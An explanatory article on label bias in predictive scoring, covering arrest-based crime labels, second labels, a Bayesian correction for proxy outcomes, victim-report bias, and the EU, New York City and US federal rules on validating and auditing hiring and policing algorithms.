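Whether a ratio of 1.31 is plausible depends on the offences. The racial gap in marijuana arrests per user is much larger, but the arrest rate for robbery in the 16 states is higher for White offenders. Repeat offending also matters, because $c$ is the chance that police catch a person at least once. If every reoffender commits 20 offences and White reoffenders face a 5% chance of arrest each time, their catch rate is 64%, like the persistent thief's. For Black reoffenders' catch rate to be 1.31 times as high, their chance of arrest each time would have to be 8.8%, which is 1.75 times the White reoffenders' chance.

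The conclusion about Broward County is therefore fairly fragile if the label counts drug arrests, and more robust if it counts only violence. A good sensitivity analysis also tests the effect of errors in both directions, which Zilka and colleagues did not do.

### Better labels, and more than one

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude from the hospital case that label bias is fixable, and that developers need to change the label rather than the statistical technique. This works if a better label exists and somebody can tell that it is better. A parole board that cares about violence could leave drug arrests out of its label, but it would then have fewer rearrests to learn from. An employer can use sales figures instead of managers' opinions, but it has those figures only for people it hired. To learn about applicants it would otherwise reject, it would have to hire some of them.

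A second label can help to check the first. Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, work out what it can reveal. Suppose an employer trains a model on managers' ratings and also has sales records. In their framework, sales are an unbiased label if men and women who are equally good at the job have the same distribution of sales. In symbols, with $A$ for the group, $Y$ for the target and $Y_2$ for the second label,

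$$Y_2\perp A\mid Y$$

If this holds, and men and women with the same score have different sales, the score must be miscalibrated for true performance. Equal sales don't prove that the score is fair, because sales may depend so much on luck that a real difference doesn't show up. A second label is therefore better at exposing a problem than at ruling one out. The employer also has to know that the sales figures are unbiased, which they can't learn from the data. If managers give men the richer sales territories, for example, both labels are wrong.

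Averaging several labels removes errors that differ between them, but not errors they share. Combining rearrest with reconviction, for example, doesn't recover the offences that police missed.

The same is true of several managers' opinions. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat each human label as a measurement with three kinds of error:

$$Y_{ijt}=\mu_j+\beta_j+\rho_i+\sigma_{ijt}$$

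For ratings, $Y_{ijt}$ is the score that manager $i$ gives employee $j$ on occasion $t$, and $\mu_j$ is the employee's true merit. The error $\beta_j$ reflects how hard the employee is to judge, $\rho_i$ reflects the manager's usual harshness or generosity, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ reflects mood and distraction. Chew and colleagues tested the model on a language task and found evidence of all these components. A firm could use the model to spot a harsh manager if several managers rated the same people. But if every manager underrates women's potential, their ratings will agree, and the shared error will look like part of $\mu_j$.

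### Treating the target as hidden

A more ambitious repair is to include the target in the model as an unknown quantity. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, do this for the policing model by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues. Their version describes crime, $u$, and arrests, $y$, separately:

$$u\sim\text{normal}(\beta X,\ \sigma_u)\qquad y\sim\text{normal}(\alpha X+\gamma u,\ \sigma_y)$$

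$X$ is the level of police enforcement in a person's neighbourhood. As before, $\alpha$ is its direct effect on arrests, $\beta$ is its link with crime, and $\gamma$ is the effect of crime on arrests. Arrest data alone can't determine all of these numbers, because many combinations fit equally well. The researchers therefore have to supply a *prior* for each one, which states which values they consider likely before seeing the data. The computer then uses the priors and the arrest data to estimate how much crime each person committed.

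In simulations, this model predicted crime better than regressions with or without neighbourhood as a feature, and almost as well as a model trained on the simulated crimes themselves. Mikhaeil and colleagues can therefore keep a misleading feature that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues would drop, because the model corrects for the feature's effect on arrests.

The test favoured the model, however, because the researchers centred the priors for $\beta$ and $\gamma$ on the true values. Predictions became less accurate when they used wrong values for either, and a wrong $\beta$ contributed most to the return of errors that varied by neighbourhood. They write that the true crime rate cannot be known, so any prediction of crime from arrests rests partly on assumptions that nobody can test. The model makes those assumptions visible and lets a researcher vary them.

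Their second example is diabetes, where outside knowledge is much better. In an American health survey, people reported whether a doctor had diagnosed them with diabetes and had their blood sugar measured. Earlier research had estimated that 29% of diabetics without health insurance were undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. Suppose 10% of each group has diabetes. A model trained on diagnoses would learn rates of 7.1% for uninsured people and 8.4% for insured people, wrongly ranking the uninsured as lower risk. Dividing each rate by the share of diabetics diagnosed in that group, 71% and 84%, gives the correct 10% for both.

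Mikhaeil and colleagues used a more detailed version of this correction, in which uninsured people need more severe symptoms to get a diagnosis. The model's predictions were well calibrated against the blood tests, which were not used to fit it. Ordinary regressions on diagnoses underestimated the risk, and adding insurance status as a feature made the underestimate worse for uninsured people.

The same division would correct rearrest rates if anyone had catch rates as reliable as the diabetes figures. Even then, a correction that depends on race would treat people with identical records differently, which Mikhaeil and colleagues warn may be unlawful in the United States.

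### Victim reports and independent checks

Police can base forecasts on victims' crime reports instead of arrests. This weakens the feedback loop, but it leaves out crimes without a victim and assumes that people in different areas are equally likely to report crimes.

The victim survey gives good reasons to doubt that assumption. If its reporting rates for each age group held everywhere, a district where all the victims of violence were aged 12 to 17 would need more than two and a half times as much violence to produce as many reports as one where all were 65 or over. Real districts are more mixed, but they also differ in types of crime and in how much residents trust the police. A department could divide each district's reports by an estimated reporting rate, but the national victim survey was not designed to measure single neighbourhoods. The urn correction doesn't help, because it adjusts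 only for where police go.

The last repair is to watch a separate measure and stop optimising the proxy if that measure gets worse while the proxy improves. If recorded burglaries fall but a survey finds as many burgled households as before, the police chief should suspect the records. Homicide counts served as a similar check in the argument over Washington's crime figures. This works only if nobody is under pressure to improve the separate measure, because otherwise it becomes another proxy.

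It also assumes that the measure is precise enough to give a warning. Suppose a city surveys 2,000 households each year, and the share that suffered a burglary rises from 5% to 6%. The margin of error on that one-point difference is about 1.4 points, so the city couldn't tell whether burglary had really risen by a fifth or the difference was due to chance. It would have to survey more people, or wait for several years of results while the software stayed in use.

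### What the law asks for

Laws on these systems can require a comparison of outcomes between groups, evidence that the score measures what it claims to measure, or both. A tool can pass one test and fail the other. For example, hiring by lottery would tend to select men and women at equal rates, but the lottery "score" would measure nothing about the applicants.

| Rule | Does it compare groups? | Does it ask what the score measures? |
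|---|---|---|
| EU ban on predicting crime from profiling alone | No | No |
| EU rules for hiring software, from December 2027 | Yes, developers must look for bias | Partly, developers must state what their data are meant to measure |
| New York City's bias-audit law | Yes | No |
| US federal discrimination law (Title VII) | Yes | Yes, if the tool disproportionately harms a group |

The ban in the EU's AI Act exempts software that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Otherwise the ban applies however accurate the software is, so a developer can't avoid it by proving that a score is valid.

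The EU AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems cover hiring software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. They were due to apply from August 2026, but a regulation that came into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Employers will have to tell workers about such systems, keep people in charge of them and watch for discriminatory effects, according to National Law Review's *EU Nears Approval of Agreement to Delay Rules for AI Use* (2026). Leaving the final decision to a recruiter won't necessarily exempt a tool. The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that the European Commission's draft guidance takes into account how much the software influences the decision in practice.

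The Act's data rules come closest to requiring a check of construct validity. Developers of high-risk systems must state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. A developer who trains on past hires would have to write down what a past hire is meant to represent. That assumption may be false, but a regulator can question it once it is written down.

Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates to get an independent bias audit of the tool every year and publish a summary of the results. The auditor compares selection rates or scores by sex, race and ethnicity. The law sets no minimum result and doesn't require the auditor to check whether people with high scores do the job better.

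Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, if a hiring test disproportionately excludes a protected group, the employer must show that the test is "job-related" and consistent with business necessity. The federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures have explained how to do this since 1978. They also include the "four-fifths rule", which treats a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of a disproportionate effect. If a firm hires 50% of its male applicants and 35% of its female applicants, the ratio is 70%, and the firm should be ready to defend its test. It can do so by showing that people with higher scores perform better at work, although the measure of performance may itself be a manager's biased rating.

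The federal government is withdrawing from this system. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has told its staff to close most cases based only on disparate impact, according to Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact*. In October 2026 the commission sent the White House, for review, a final rule that would rescind the interpretive parts of its version of the Guidelines, which probably include the advice on validation. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that the commission's agenda gave January 2027 as the effective date. A Justice Department opinion from June would go further by treating common procedures such as aptitude tests and background checks as presumptively job-related, so applicants would have to show that an equally effective and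 less harmful alternative exists.

On 28 October the Commission also rescinded its 2012 guidance on criminal records. That guidance had warned employers that an arrest alone does not establish that someone committed a crime, according to Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026).

Title VII has not changed, so private plaintiffs such as those suing Workday can still demand that an employer justify its test. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that employers would lose the protection they get from following the Guidelines but could still be held liable. Some states, including Illinois and New Jersey, are strengthening their own rules. But the Commission has also proposed ending the Guidelines' requirement to keep validation studies and data on applicants' race and sex. Without those records, it would be harder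 for an employer to show that its test measures ability and for applicants to show that the test excludes them.
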